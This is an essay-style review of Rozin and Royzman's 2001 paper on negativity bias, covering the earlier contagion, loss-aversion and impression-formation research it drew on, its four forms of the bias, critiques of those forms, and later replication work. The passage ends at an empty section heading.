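# Rozin and Royzman's 2001 paper on negativity bias

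## Disgust, contagion and asymmetry research before 2001

In their 2001 review article *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, University of Pennsylvania psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman argued that people and animals generally give bad things more weight than comparable good ones. They called this tendency negativity bias and divided it into four forms. Bad events have stronger effects than good ones, their effects grow faster as the events get closer, they dominate when good and bad are combined, and they draw more varied descriptions and responses. Contamination was their clearest case. A cockroach that touches a plate of food ruins the meal, but touching a plate of cockroaches with a delicacy doesn't make them edible.

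Psychologists, including Rozin, still cite the article. *Contamination, association, or social communication* (Fedotova and Rozin, 2018) cites it for the claim that Western samples show contamination much more widely and strongly than its positive counterpart. The idea also appears outside psychology, in arguments about whether the public fears nuclear waste or artificial intelligence more than it should.

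Most of the evidence in the article predated it. Some came from Rozin's laboratory, where he had spent years studying disgust. The rest came from animal learning, economics and the study of how people judge one another.

### Contagion

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the anthropologists Edward Tylor, James Frazer and Marcel Mauss described a belief in contagion, which they thought was typical of traditional societies. According to this belief, when two things touch, something of one passes into the other and stays there.

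Rozin and his colleagues began studying contagion through their work on food. Haidt and colleagues (1997), in *Body, Psyche and Culture*, point out that taste is not why Americans refuse to eat a fried cockroach. People are disgusted mostly by the idea of what a thing is or where it has been. If that is right, good food should also become disgusting because of where it has been, which an experimenter can control.

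In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (1986), Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff tested 50 participants. They put a dead, sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice, in a flavour the participant liked, and took it out again. Participants then showed a strong aversion to drinking the juice. Sterilising the insect removed the obvious medical reason for refusing, and participants in such studies generally see this. According to *Head versus heart*, a later paper on the same kind of reaction, they often laugh at themselves or almost apologise. Nemeroff and Rozin later described the 1986 procedure in a chapter of *Imagining the Impossible* (2000), edited by Rosengren, Johnson and Harris.

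Another procedure from the 1986 study makes it even harder to attribute the refusal to a mistaken belief. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a shop-bought box into two clean bottles. They then chose which bottle to label as sucrose and which to label as sodium cyanide. Many were reluctant to sip sugar water from the bottle with the cyanide label, though they knew what was in it. In a follow-up, the reluctance persisted even when the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison".

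In the 1986 study, people found a laundered shirt less desirable if someone they disliked had worn it than if the wearer was someone they liked or felt neutral about. Rozin, Nemeroff and colleagues (1989) followed this up in *Operation of the Sympathetic Magical Law of Contagion in Interpersonal Attitudes among Americans*, using a questionnaire about objects that liked and disliked people had touched. Summing up this study and a later one, Nemeroff and Rozin report that virtually every participant showed negative contagion, where contact lowers an object's value, but only about a third showed positive contagion, where contact raises it. The difference remained even when participants could name their own source of goodness, such as Mother Teresa or Princess Diana.

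One result from the 1989 questionnaire fits the asymmetry less well. Students imagined that someone else had their old hairbrush or a lock of their hair. About 30% felt some discomfort if the new owner was a disliked or unsavoury person, and about 37% felt some pleasure if it was a friend or lover. The effects were small, but on this measure the negative response was no more common than the positive one.

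The studies with the most exact numbers concern AIDS, which Nemeroff and Rozin chose partly because people's ideas of it mixed infection with moral judgment. Participants rated how they would feel about wearing a particular laundered sweater, on a scale from −100 (the worst feeling imaginable) to +100 (the best). Rozin, Markwith and Nemeroff (1992) found that ratings were much lower for a sweater that a person with AIDS had worn for a day than for one that such a person had owned but never worn. Even five minutes of wear produced a significant drop. When participants rated a sweater at intervals from one day to one year after it was last worn, 54% gave the same rating each time, and across the whole group 92% of the first day's effect remained after a year.

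The effect of the five-minute wearing is an example of dose insensitivity, in which a tiny contact produces almost as strong a reaction as a large one. In a starker example from Nemeroff and Rozin, participants rated how they would feel on learning that a single live AIDS virus had entered their body, and their ratings were as negative as for 100, 10,000 or a million viruses. Nemeroff, Brinkman and Woodward (1994), in *Magical Contagion and AIDS Risk Perception in a College Population*, surveyed 399 students about the same features of contagion. In that survey, 43% of participants could name no place on the body of a person with AIDS that they would be as comfortable touching as the same place on a healthy stranger.

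Fearing one virus as much as a million is not clearly irrational, since viruses multiply. Nemeroff and Rozin suggest that belief in contagion may have begun as a sensible response to infection, where a trace can do as much harm as a large dose. The washed sweater is better evidence that the response extends beyond infection, as is an interview study that Nemeroff and Rozin ran with 36 people in 1994. They asked how participants would feel about wearing a contaminated sweater after various attempts to purify it, reasoning that what removes a taint shows what people take it to be. Washing and sterilising worked fairly well for illness and filth, but washing did much less for taint from an enemy or an evil person, where the best remedy was contact with someone good. Only about two-thirds of participants followed this pattern. A sixth treated every taint as a physical residue, and another sixth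 treated every taint as spiritual.

The imbalance in all these comparisons might come partly from the choice of examples. Nobody has shown that a disliked person is disliked exactly as much as a liked person is liked, or found something as pleasant as a cockroach is unpleasant. Work with rats and with money offered ways around this problem.

### Pulling rats and reluctant sellers

Rozin and Royzman took their main animal evidence from an experiment that J. S. Brown published in 1948. Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food at the end of an alley from several distances. He also measured how hard rats pulled away from the end of an alley where they had been shocked. Both pulls grew stronger nearer the end, but the pull away from shock grew more steeply. Brown found this at two levels of motivation, which he varied by making the rats hungrier or the shock stronger.

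Brown's result is attractive because it compares slopes, so it does not require the food to be exactly as good as the shock is bad. Suppose the pull towards food at distance *d* is *a* − *bd* and the pull away from shock is *c* − *ed*. Brown found that *e* is larger than *b*. A change in the overall strength of either motive would alter *a* or *c*, the heights of the lines. The psychologist Neal Miller, who summarised this line of work in 1944, held that the strength of motivation affected the height of a gradient but not its slope. Lines with different slopes can also cross, so the attraction may be stronger at a distance and the aversion stronger close up.

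Miller's explanation makes little use of valence. Hunger comes from inside the rat and is about the same at every point in the alley, but the shock comes from outside, so fear of it ought to depend heavily on how near it is. If Miller was right, the steep slope comes from the motive's external source, and a reward that attracted an animal mainly through outside cues should also produce one. Brown's set-up cannot test that prediction. Rozin and Royzman acknowledge that it also cannot separate distance from time, because a rat nearer the end of the alley is also nearer the moment of being fed or shocked.

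In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. A central part of the theory is loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. For example, losing $50 hurts more than winning $50 pleases. If *v* is the subjective value of a change in what someone has, then −*v*(−*x*) is greater than *v*(*x*) for a gain or loss of size *x*.

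Rozin and Royzman considered the endowment effect the purest demonstration of the asymmetry between losses and gains. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported it in 1990. Experimenters give an object to some participants at random, then compare the price owners would accept for it with the price non-owners would pay. In a number of cases, owners value the object at around twice as much as non-owners do. Because ownership is random, prior fondness for the object cannot explain the gap. The usual interpretation is that owners are considering a loss, while buyers are considering a gain.

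Howard Bloom and Douglas Price found a similar asymmetry outside the laboratory in 1975. Economic downturns reduced the governing party's vote in American elections, while upturns barely increased it. But Rozin and Royzman allowed for exceptions to loss aversion. In their own unpublished data, plain gains and losses of money did not reliably produce it. They suspected that money puts people in a calculating frame of mind because it is so easy to exchange for other things.

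### Impressions of people

The longest line of research on the asymmetry concerns how people judge character. It goes back to 1946, when Solomon Asch gave participants lists of traits describing an imaginary person and asked for their impressions of him. Different groups saw lists that differed in one word or in the order of the words. Asch wanted to show that people form an impression of a whole person rather than adding up separate traits, and he was not looking for a negativity bias. Later researchers used his method to mix good traits with bad, and repeatedly found that the bad ones counted for more.

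Two explanations competed with the idea that badness is powerful in itself. David Kanouse and L. Reid Hanson suggested in 1972 that bad events are rarer and so stand out against a mostly pleasant background. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in 1989 that the explanation was diagnosticity, or how much a piece of information reveals about which category a person or thing belongs to. A perfectly diagnostic feature is one that every member of a category has and nothing else does. Rozin and Royzman's example is the placenta in mammals.

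Diagnosticity could produce a negativity bias even in someone with no special feeling about bad things. In an invented example, honest people lie on 3% of the occasions when they could, and dishonest people on 30%. A lie is then ten times as likely from a dishonest person as from an honest one. A truthful statement is only about 1.4 times as likely from an honest person (97% against 70%), because even dishonest people mostly tell the truth. An observer would therefore be right to give one lie as much weight as about seven truthful statements.

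The same reasoning predicts the opposite bias wherever good behaviour is more revealing than bad. This is true of ability, because clever people do stupid things fairly often but stupid people can rarely do brilliant ones. When Skowronski and Carlston tested this in 1992, dishonest acts outweighed honest ones, as usual, but intelligent acts outweighed stupid ones. Someone who behaves very intelligently once and stupidly three times still comes across as intelligent. This is hard to explain if bad information carries more weight simply because it is bad. Rozin and Royzman accepted that diagnosticity, or how revealing a behaviour is, explains much of the pattern, though not all of it.

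In 2000, Michael Lupfer, Matthew Weeks and Susan Dupuis noticed that nearly all the evidence for the bias came from descriptions containing both good and bad traits. When they compared wholly good descriptions with wholly bad ones, they found no bias. This counts against the idea that every bad trait carries extra weight wherever it occurs, and it gave Rozin and Royzman a reason to concentrate on mixtures of good and bad.

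### Rare but urgent

By the late 1970s there was also a substantial literature on positivity bias, a tendency to favour the good. Margaret Matlin and David Stang collected evidence of it in *The Pollyanna Principle* (1978). People use positive words more often than negative ones, for instance, and their memories tend to become more positive over time. A theory of negativity bias had to allow for these findings.

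The Belgian psychologist Guido Peeters and his colleagues offered a way to reconcile the bias toward expecting good events with the bias toward watching for bad ones. They observed that bad events are much rarer than good ones but more urgent. An animal or a person does well to expect the good, since that is what usually happens, while staying alert for the bad, since a mistake there may do serious harm. On this view, both biases are real adaptations to the same world, and the useful question is which situations bring out each one. Rozin and Royzman adopted much of this framework, and the diagnosticity results are consistent with it.

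*Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a review by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), covered nearly the same subject as Rozin and Royzman's paper and was written independently in the same period, with both published that year. Its evolutionary argument, which is close to Peeters's point about urgency, is that ignoring a danger even once may leave someone maimed or dead, whereas ignoring an opportunity may lead to regret.

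Baumeister and colleagues wrote to the mailing list of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, received about 100 replies, and used these to start a search across topics from marriage to learning. They cite a 1978 study of people who had won a lottery or been paralysed in an accident about a year earlier. The winners were no happier than a comparison group, while the accident victims were significantly less happy. Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can show that a lottery win and paralysis are events of equal size. They put more trust in diary studies, which cover all of a day's events. In one of these, a bad day affected how people felt the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect.

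Baumeister and colleagues reported hardly any exceptions to their rule, while Rozin and Royzman found a fair number in language, memory and judgments of ability. Baumeister and colleagues say they looked for contrary patterns, but their search began with colleagues' suggestions, which is a poor way to estimate how common exceptions are. They mostly compared the separate effects of good and bad events, and allowed that many good events can together outweigh a single bad one. Rozin and Royzman were more interested in what happens when good and bad meet in the same object, as in the glass of juice.

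## The 2001 paper and its four forms of negativity bias

Rozin and Royzman divided negativity bias into four forms because evidence for one need not support the others. For example, someone might hate losing money more than they enjoy winning it and still form balanced impressions of people. Rozin and Royzman were most confident in the form that concerns mixtures of good and bad, and much less confident in the one that Brown's rats illustrated.

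### The four forms

Negative potency means that a bad event has more subjective force than a good event of equal objective size. Loss aversion is the standard example. Rozin and Royzman thought the principle was generally right but hard to demonstrate, because demonstrating it requires a scale on which good and bad events can be equal, such as dollars or degrees of temperature. The endowment effect avoids this difficulty only because owners and buyers consider the same object.

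The second form is steeper negative gradients, meaning that as an event comes nearer in space or time, aversion to a bad one rises faster than attraction to a good one. Rozin and Royzman called the evidence for this "minimal but provocative", and they considered whether potency could explain it. If each extra unit of something bad has more effect than an extra unit of something good, aversion will rise faster as a result. They kept the two forms separate because the psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues held that people's overall response to very weak stimuli is slightly positive. In that case bad events have less effect than good ones at a distance and more effect close up, whereas potency alone could give them more effect at every distance.

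The different slopes also imply that a mixed event feels worse as it gets closer. In the notation used above for Brown's rats, the net feeling at distance *d* is (*a* − *c*) + (*e* − *b*)*d*, which falls as *d* shrinks because *e* is larger than *b*. With a colleague, Rozin and Royzman asked people to rate a day with one good event and one bad one. People rated the day more negatively when it was tomorrow than when it was a month away. This comparison varies only time, which was not possible in Brown's alley. But the study was unpublished, and they gave neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference.

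Negativity dominance means that people judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of their separate judgments of its parts. Rozin and Royzman considered this the most robust and most common form of negativity bias, and they used money to distinguish it from potency. An example of potency is that losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good. If losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good, the extra $50 has compensated for potency, so the two events together should feel neutral. Dominance is present if the pair still feels bad, even though the person is $50 richer.

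Prospect theory gives no reason to expect this result, and the example is hard to test. When Rozin and Royzman asked people to judge losing and gaining $100 together, most were surprised by the question and answered "zero". Rozin and Royzman suggested using things that people cannot subtract so easily, such as a food rated +4 and a piece of music rated −4.

Dominance is simultaneous when the good and bad belong to one whole, as when someone forms an impression from a list of a person's virtues and faults. It is successive when one comes after the other and might cancel it, as when a murderer later saves lives. Rozin and Royzman classify the example of the cockroach on the plate of food as successive.

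When good and bad elements appear together, the good one sometimes even seems to make the bad one worse. Milton Rokeach and Gilbert Rothman reported in 1965 that people could judge an "irresponsible father" more harshly than someone who was simply "irresponsible". If people were adding up the values of the words, the respectable word "father" should have softened their judgment. But a simpler explanation is that irresponsibility does more harm in a father.

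Finally, negative differentiation means that people describe, explain and respond to bad things in more varied ways than they do good things. Rozin and Royzman cite evidence that people have more words for bad things, distinguish more negative emotions than positive ones and look harder for the causes of bad events. They also considered a fifth form, slower adaptation to bad events than to good ones, but left it out because there was little evidence for it and it might be a by-product of potency.

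### The problem of matching good with bad

Rozin and Royzman listed seven kinds of argument for negativity bias. The difficulty of matching good and bad events of equal size affects all seven to some degree, because a comparison means little if the bad event was bigger.

| Kind of argument | Example | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Compare reactions to good and bad events of equal objective size | Losing and winning $100 | Money is a fair measure of both |
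| Compare a mixture with separate judgments of its parts | A sweater worn by both a liked and a disliked person | Good and bad ratings use the same units |
| Look for a shift in the balance as an event approaches | A mixed day that looks worse from the day before | Little about matching, because the slopes matter more than the heights |
| Find a bad event that changes an outcome when a corresponding good one does not | Downturns cost a governing party votes, but upturns win it almost none | The two events really do correspond |
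| Find a bad thing that has no good equivalent | Psychological trauma | Nobody has overlooked the equivalent |
| Show that an outcome depends on the bad half of a pair of opposites | Pessimism, but not optimism, predicts survival with cancer | Researchers measure both halves equally well |
| Point to an obvious disparity | A cockroach on food | The good example is a fair match |

The cancer example comes from a 1996 study of 238 patients with advanced disease. Richard Schulz and colleagues scored pessimism and optimism separately, so they didn't have to decide how much optimism equals a given amount of pessimism. Eight months later, pessimistic patients were less likely to be alive, but only among those aged 30 to 59. Optimism made no significant difference at any age.

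Another way around the problem is to try to reverse animals' natural tastes in both directions. A single bout of nausea can turn an animal against a sweet drink it was born liking, but researchers who spent months trying to make animals like bitter or burning tastes almost always failed. Many humans do come to love chilli and coffee, though gradually. However, nobody has shown that the nausea in the animal studies was as strong as the rewards used to create a liking, and Rozin and Royzman acknowledged that there is no accepted way to equate the two in animals.

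In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, the philosopher Corns (2018) argues that the matching problem defeats the general claim that bad is stronger than good. Corns mainly criticises Baumeister and colleagues but extends the argument to the rest of the literature. Unless researchers measure how bad an event is separately from how strong its effects are, they can always interpret a larger effect as a sign that the event was worse. Corns also doubts the argument from missing opposites. If trauma has no positive equivalent, there is nothing to compare it with, and researchers have shown only that a momentous event has large effects. In any case, epiphanies and revelations might be equivalents.

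These objections are strong against the cockroach and trauma examples but weaker against dominance, because participants set the size of each part themselves before they judge the mixture. Dominance still depends on the rating scale, though. If someone's −50 stands for a stronger feeling than their +50, the mixture will come out negative even if combining the parts has no special effect.

Rozin and Royzman are also somewhat inconsistent about their baseline. Their definition compares the mixture with the sum of its parts, but at one point they propose comparing it with the average. Suppose someone rates one part +20 and the other −60. The sum is −40 and the average is −20, so a rating of −30 for the mixture counts as dominance only when compared with the average. This problem doesn't arise when the parts are equal and opposite, because the sum and the average are then both zero.

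### Their own data

Rozin and Royzman's own tests of dominance were mostly unpublished. The test closest to the definition used sweaters that both a liked and a disliked person had worn, in either order. Participants rated these sweaters more negatively than the sum of their ratings for a sweater worn only by the liked person and one worn only by the disliked person. Rozin and Royzman reported a similar result for foods that both desirable and undesirable people had handled while preparing them. They gave no figures for either result, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or how it varied between people.

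Rozin and Royzman described in more detail a survey that asked a few hundred introductory psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save to be forgiven for killing one person. Each rescue had to happen on a separate occasion and put the murderer's own life at risk. The median answer was 25. They used this result to argue against the view that bad acts count for more only because they are rare and revealing, since risking one's life for someone else is presumably just as rare and revealing as murder.

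The answer shows that students thought a murderer would have to save many lives to be forgiven. But nobody first asked them to rate one murder and one rescue separately, so their answer could reflect either dominance or potency. A student who thought a murder was 25 times as bad as a rescue was good could simply be adding the two up. Forgiveness also involves more than adding up good and harm. Someone might think a murderer owes the victim something that saving strangers cannot provide.

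A smaller exercise has a similar weakness. Rozin and Royzman asked 14 college students to imagine a red button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. Pressing it would also give another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure in one version, or ten people a minute each in the other. All 14 students refused to press it in either version. When asked what would change their minds, nobody gave a figure below 800 minutes in the first version, and all but one said no number of people would be enough in the second.

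Rozin and Royzman called these data informal and took them as a sign that people regard pain as more real than pleasure. The students may instead have objected to hurting one person for someone else's benefit. Giving the pain and the pleasure to the same person, with that person's consent, would remove that objection.

As evidence of differentiation, Rozin and Royzman listed 31 words that describe pain, such as "gnawing", "stabbing" and "throbbing", and 14 that describe pleasure, drawn partly from a review of erotic literature. Five words, including "deep" and "sharp", are on both lists. The difference is large, but Rozin and Royzman chose the words themselves, and Matlin and Stang had found no clear answer when they reviewed studies that counted distinct positive and negative words across the language.

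A 1966 review of 172 introductory psychology textbooks found 30 terms for unpleasant emotions and 20 for pleasant ones. Rozin and Royzman noticed an exception in the *Natyashastra*, an ancient Hindu text that lists equal numbers of positive and negative emotions. All the other classifications they compared were Western, so the imbalance may be partly cultural.

They also searched 17 languages for words for bad things that have no positive counterpart. Almost all the languages had a word for "risk" but no single word for the chance of something good. "Opportunity" does not quite work in English, because nobody says a patient has a 50% opportunity of walking again. "Accident" and "catastrophe" have no simple opposite either, and "saviour", the nearest opposite of "murderer", usually means someone who has saved many lives.

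The survey covered 20 languages by the time it was published in 2010. Jarrett (2010), in *How language reflects the balance of good and bad in the world*, reports that the researchers interviewed only one speaker of each, and a single speaker can easily fail to think of a word. The examples also don't show how common such gaps are across a whole vocabulary. In *Bad Is Not Always Stronger Than Good*, Cohen and Vishkin later found across 308 languages that negative concepts were more prevalent than their positive opposites only for existential threats, such as danger.

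### Why bad might outweigh good

Rozin and Royzman thought that several causes contributed to negativity bias and that different causes explained different forms of it.

Rozin and Royzman's evolutionary argument for potency is that an animal that misses a chance to mate will usually get another, but one that dies has no more chances. Natural selection should therefore favour animals that put avoiding death first. From this they predicted that loss aversion might change with age as people's capacity to reproduce declines, and that a difference between men and women might appear around menopause. They added that older people can still help their children and grandchildren, which would weaken the effect.

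Threats also tend to develop fast, and an animal cannot learn about predators by trial and error, so it needs a quick and perhaps inborn response. Threats call for a wider range of responses than opportunities do. An animal usually just approaches something good, but faced with a threat it may have to fight, freeze, back away or run. Choosing among these takes more appraisal, which could explain why people distinguish more negative emotions. This argument applies to differentiation but does little to explain the other forms.

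Other explanations rely on the rarity of bad events. One is diagnosticity, and another concerns the point that people treat as neutral. In an invented example, good events are worth +10 and bad ones −10. If most events are good, people get used to them, and the neutral point might rise to +4. A good event is then only 6 points above neutral, while a bad one is 14 points below it. By the same reasoning, good outcomes should have more force where bad ones are common, as in gambling or very difficult tasks.

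Rozin and Royzman counted rarity and informativeness as causes of negativity bias, but Corns considers them rival explanations. If an insult from a partner hurts because it is unexpected, its badness may contribute nothing to the effect, and an equally unexpected kindness should have just as much effect. Results on how people judge ability support this view, because the more revealing behaviour has more influence even though it is good. But Rozin and Royzman thought that rarity could not explain differentiation or contagion.

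Rozin and Royzman also suggested that people seek purity and perfection. There are many ways to fall short of perfection, and a single flaw is enough, so an object judged by that standard has much more to lose than to gain. Collectors, for example, pay far more for unused items, and people will pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount. This idea fits dominance well when people want perfection, but less well when they are content with something good enough, as they often are.

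### Is the appeal to contagion circular?

Rozin and Royzman described contagion both as a domain where negativity bias occurs and as a theory of why it occurs, which risks circularity. If the evidence that bad things are more contagious than good ones is that a cockroach ruins juice, then contagion adds nothing as an explanation of why the juice is ruined.

Rozin and Royzman partly answer this criticism with their account of germs. No obvious good thing multiplies as germs do, and they proposed that a response suited to infection later extended to other areas of life, including morality. This would explain the imbalance without relying on the juice experiment, but it is hard to test.

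The idea has more content when applied to impressions of people, where it implies that a bad trait changes how observers see the good traits beside it, rather than just outweighing them. A researcher could test this by asking observers to rate each good trait again after they learn of the bad one. Another test could use a 21-item measure of sensitivity to contagion, on which people differ widely, that Nemeroff and Rozin describe in their chapter for Rosengren and colleagues. If contagion underlies dominance in general, people who score high should also more readily let one fault spoil their impression of a person. Rozin and Royzman reported neither kind of test. They pointed out that the most robust cases of the bias involve good and bad together, as contagion would require, but a desire for purity would produce the same pattern.

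Rozin and Royzman used racial classification as an example of contagion without physical contact. Under the "one-drop rule" in parts of the United States, any known African ancestry made a person Black. They found no law under which one drop of white ancestry made a person white. The rule resembles dose insensitivity, but it is weak evidence about how people weigh good and bad in general, because it also served the people who imposed it by keeping anyone of mixed ancestry out of the privileged group.

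Communities can also set limits on contagion. In Jewish dietary law, according to Nemeroff and Rozin, kosher food stays kosher after accidental contamination if the contaminant makes up less than one-sixtieth of the volume.

### Exceptions

Rozin and Royzman conceded that positive words are more frequent than negative ones, another exception to negativity bias besides judgments of ability. Jarrett cites a 100-million-word collection of English in which "good" appears 795 times per million words and "bad" 153 times. Positive words also tend to be the basic ones. English has "unhappy" but not "unsad", and the scale from happy to sad is called happiness. Rozin and Royzman attributed this to good events being more common, which is also why bad events are informative. Languages tend to have short, simple words for common things.

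Long-term memory was a more difficult exception. Matlin and Stang had reviewed well over 100 findings, and in most of them people remembered pleasant things better, especially after longer delays. This was a problem because people should remember bad events better if those events attract more attention. The greater number of good events cannot fully explain the result, because some studies checked people's memories against their diaries. Rozin and Royzman preferred the psychologist Shelley Taylor's 1991 explanation that people work to neutralise bad memories over time. On this view, the fading of bad memories is a sign of how strongly bad events affect people.

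Corns objects to this kind of reasoning because if remembering a bad event for longer and forgetting it sooner both show that it is strong, no result about memory could count against the bias. Taylor's explanation can avoid this objection only if researchers observe the neutralising process separately, for example by showing that bad memories last when people have no chance to work on them.

The last exception was simple gains and losses of money. A survey of potential jurors in Philadelphia, reported in *Head versus heart*, later supported Rozin and Royzman's suspicion that money encourages calculation. Some rated how they would feel about wearing a laundered sweater that a convicted murderer had worn, and only 17% showed no aversion. Others said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it, and 66% would pay nothing. This complicates research on potency, which usually uses money to establish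 that a gain and a loss are equal.

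## Tests and citations of the paper since 2001

Psychologists and economists have published hundreds of estimates of loss aversion, the usual example of what Rozin and Royzman call potency, but have paid much less attention to gradients. Rozin continued to test contagion, and other researchers have asked whether the asymmetry between negative and positive events lies in people's minds or in the world they learn from.

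### Losses and gains

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, took 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and combined them. λ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size. The average was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. At a λ of 2, someone who otherwise didn't mind risk would accept a coin flip that might cost them $10 only if it might win them at least $20.

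Two other meta-analyses found weaker evidence for loss aversion. In an analysis first circulated in 2018, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found an average of only 1.31, and just six of their 19 studies showed significant loss aversion. Yechiam and Zeif titled their 2025 reanalysis *Loss aversion is not robust*.

Much of the dispute over loss aversion is about small sums. Yechiam reported in 2018 that in early studies of how people value money, very large losses carried extra weight but smaller ones often did not. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, covers a later exchange. Mrkva and colleagues defended loss aversion in 2020, while accepting that its strength varies. Zeif and Yechiam reproduced the 2020 findings in 2022 using the original procedure. But in five studies with 2,001 participants, where gains and losses were symmetrical and came in random order,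 they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

The layout could matter because people judge a sum partly by the other sums around it. For example, if an experiment offered gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20, a $20 loss would be the largest possible loss, while a $20 gain would be only average. Participants might then look loss-averse even if they aren't generally so.

The endowment effect, which Rozin and Royzman considered the purest demonstration, is also open to question. Collins (2019) points out in the blog essay *The case against loss aversion* that owners may keep what they have out of inertia, and concludes that loss aversion is conditional, appearing mostly when the stakes are material and turning down a bet is not the default. Chapman and colleagues reported in 2024 that about a quarter of people in college-aged laboratory samples were gain-seeking, meaning that they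 gave gains more weight than losses.

Potency should also affect behaviour other than betting. Earlier results suggested that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain. Zeif and Yechiam (2025) followed these up in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating* and found evidence favouring no difference.

None of this would have surprised Rozin and Royzman much, since plain gains and losses of money did not reliably produce loss aversion in their own data. Their explanation fits the later work less well. If money weakens the effect by encouraging calculation, it should do so for $10,000 as well as for $10, but the later work suggests that the size of the loss matters. Many psychologists still treat an average λ of about 2 as settled. Arioli, Cattaneo and Canessa (2026), in *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness*, describe the evidence for it as robust and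 mention the two contrary meta-analyses only in a parenthesis.

### Nearness

Steeper negative gradients have received little of this attention. Corns lists 17 things that Baumeister and colleagues treat as signs of strength, including better memory and effects on how long marriages last. The list does not include a faster rise in negativity as an event gets closer.

Research on delayed payments offers indirect evidence against the claim that bad events gain strength faster than good ones as they approach. People usually discount future gains more heavily than future losses. Suppose that winning $100 in a year feels as good as winning $70 today, and losing $100 in a year feels as bad as losing $85 today. As the year passes, the gain grows by 30 and the loss by only 15. If each dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar won, the loss also grows by 30, the same as the gain. This does not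 refute the claim, because dread of an operation may grow differently from dread of a bill. A direct test would ask the same people to rate a good event and an equally strong bad one several times as the date approached.

### What a touch leaves behind

The early contagion experiments did not show why people refuse juice that a cockroach has touched. They may feel that something of the cockroach has passed into the juice, the juice may merely remind them of the cockroach, or they may refuse it to show others, or themselves, what sort of person they are. Fedotova and Rozin ran three studies to distinguish between these explanations.

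In the first, 131 people chose which of two objects they would rather handle, wear or drink. One object had touched something repellent. Fedotova and Rozin expected the other, which had not, to be the stronger reminder of the repellent thing. Participants also said which object reminded them more of it. If reminders were the whole explanation, nobody should prefer the object they found the stronger reminder.

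| Source | Object with contact | Object without contact | Preferred the object without contact | Preferred it despite finding it the stronger reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | An English dictionary he had used | A new copy of *Mein Kampf* | 47% | 30% |
| Al-Qaeda | A laundered blanket its members had used | A new blanket resembling its flag | 60% | 31% |
| Human waste | Water recycled from waste | Bottled water in a new urine cup | 69% | 21% |

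A fourth pair, involving a cockroach, could not serve as a test because about half the participants found the juice it had touched the stronger reminder. The other three pairs show that association cannot be the only cause, though in each pair fewer than a third of participants gave answers that clearly contradicted that explanation. The choice of objects was also flawed, because every object with contact had been used before, while every alternative was new. Some people may simply dislike second-hand things, and a dictionary that had belonged to an ordinary stranger would have tested this.

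The second study tested whether touching makes two objects easier to associate. Online, 194 people looked at photographs of paired objects, such as a teddy bear and a lemon, and later tried to recall which went together. They remembered an average of 2.39 out of six pairs when the objects touched and 2.38 when they were a foot apart. Recall improved only when the objects interacted, as when a belt was wrapped around a pineapple, and then only to 2.70. Contact alone therefore does little for memory, but Fedotova and Rozin concede that dipping a cockroach in juice is arguably an interaction.

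For the third study, 156 students imagined handling, in complete privacy, a freshly laundered undershirt that someone had worn for three years. Half imagined holding it and half imagined ripping it up. They rated the experience with gloves and with bare hands on a scale from −100 to +100. Ripping up Hitler's shirt already shows disapproval of him, so if gloves were a social signal, they should matter less to people who were ripping. Instead, the average preference for gloves rose from 10 points for holding Hitler's shirt to 17 for ripping it, and from 12 to 26 for a child molester's shirt. Only the second increase was statistically significant. Participants may have thought that ripping required more contact.

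The same study gave no sign of positive contagion. If good qualities transfer by touch, people should prefer to touch the shirt of Martin Luther King or a heroic firefighter with bare hands rather than latex gloves, but on average they had no preference. Fedotova and Rozin suggest that people may imagine good essences passing through latex, or that admiration for King competes with reluctance to touch a stranger's underwear. Positive effects do appear elsewhere. Fans pay thousands of dollars for things their favourite celebrities have worn, and in 2008 Argo, Dahl and Morales reported positive contagion in shops when the other person was attractive. Even among the Hua of New Guinea, who have unusually many beliefs about good essences, contamination is more common.

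In a 2016 study, Stavrova and colleagues found that people disliked an object that an immoral person had designed but never touched. People did not react this way when the designer was physically ill. Neither association alone nor a theory in which something must pass by touch can easily explain this difference.

### When good and bad meet

Later tests of dominance are mostly indirect. For *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook devised a computer game in which players learned by trial and error which objects brought good outcomes and which brought bad ones. Players learned the bad objects better, and when they then judged new objects, resemblance to a known bad object influenced their judgments more than resemblance to a known good one.

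The first of these results could arise without any special response to badness. Players avoid objects they think are bad, so they never discover when they are wrong about them, but they soon find out if an object they thought was good is bad. The second result is closer to dominance, because a new object can resemble both a good one and a bad one.

Jablonska, Falkowski and Mackiewicz (2022) studied differentiation in *Is good more alike than bad?*, but their first experiment also included a balanced mixture. They gave 42 participants profiles of five fictitious politicians, scored from −10 to +10 on six qualities such as honesty and education. The middle candidate's slightly positive and slightly negative scores added up to zero. The candidates on either side totaled −24 and +24, so by simple addition the middle one should have been halfway between them.

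The middle candidate was much closer to the bad one. For participants who judged resemblance to an ideal politician, the good candidate was about 2.1 standard deviations from the middle one and the bad candidate only 0.9. The result was similar for those who judged resemblance to a bad politician. This looks like dominance, but nobody rated the qualities separately. The middle candidate's minuses were in honesty and education, which voters may care about more than resourcefulness. Or participants may expect a politician to have some merits, so that a total of zero already disappoints them.

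Objects and people can also lose their appeal without anything bad happening. *How positivity diminishes* (2026) describes a study in which liked scenery appeared alongside good, bad or neutral images. Neutral and bad images both reduced positive feelings about the scenery, but only bad images increased negative feelings. Anyone who measures dominance on a single scale from bad to good could confuse these two changes.

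### Are good things more alike?

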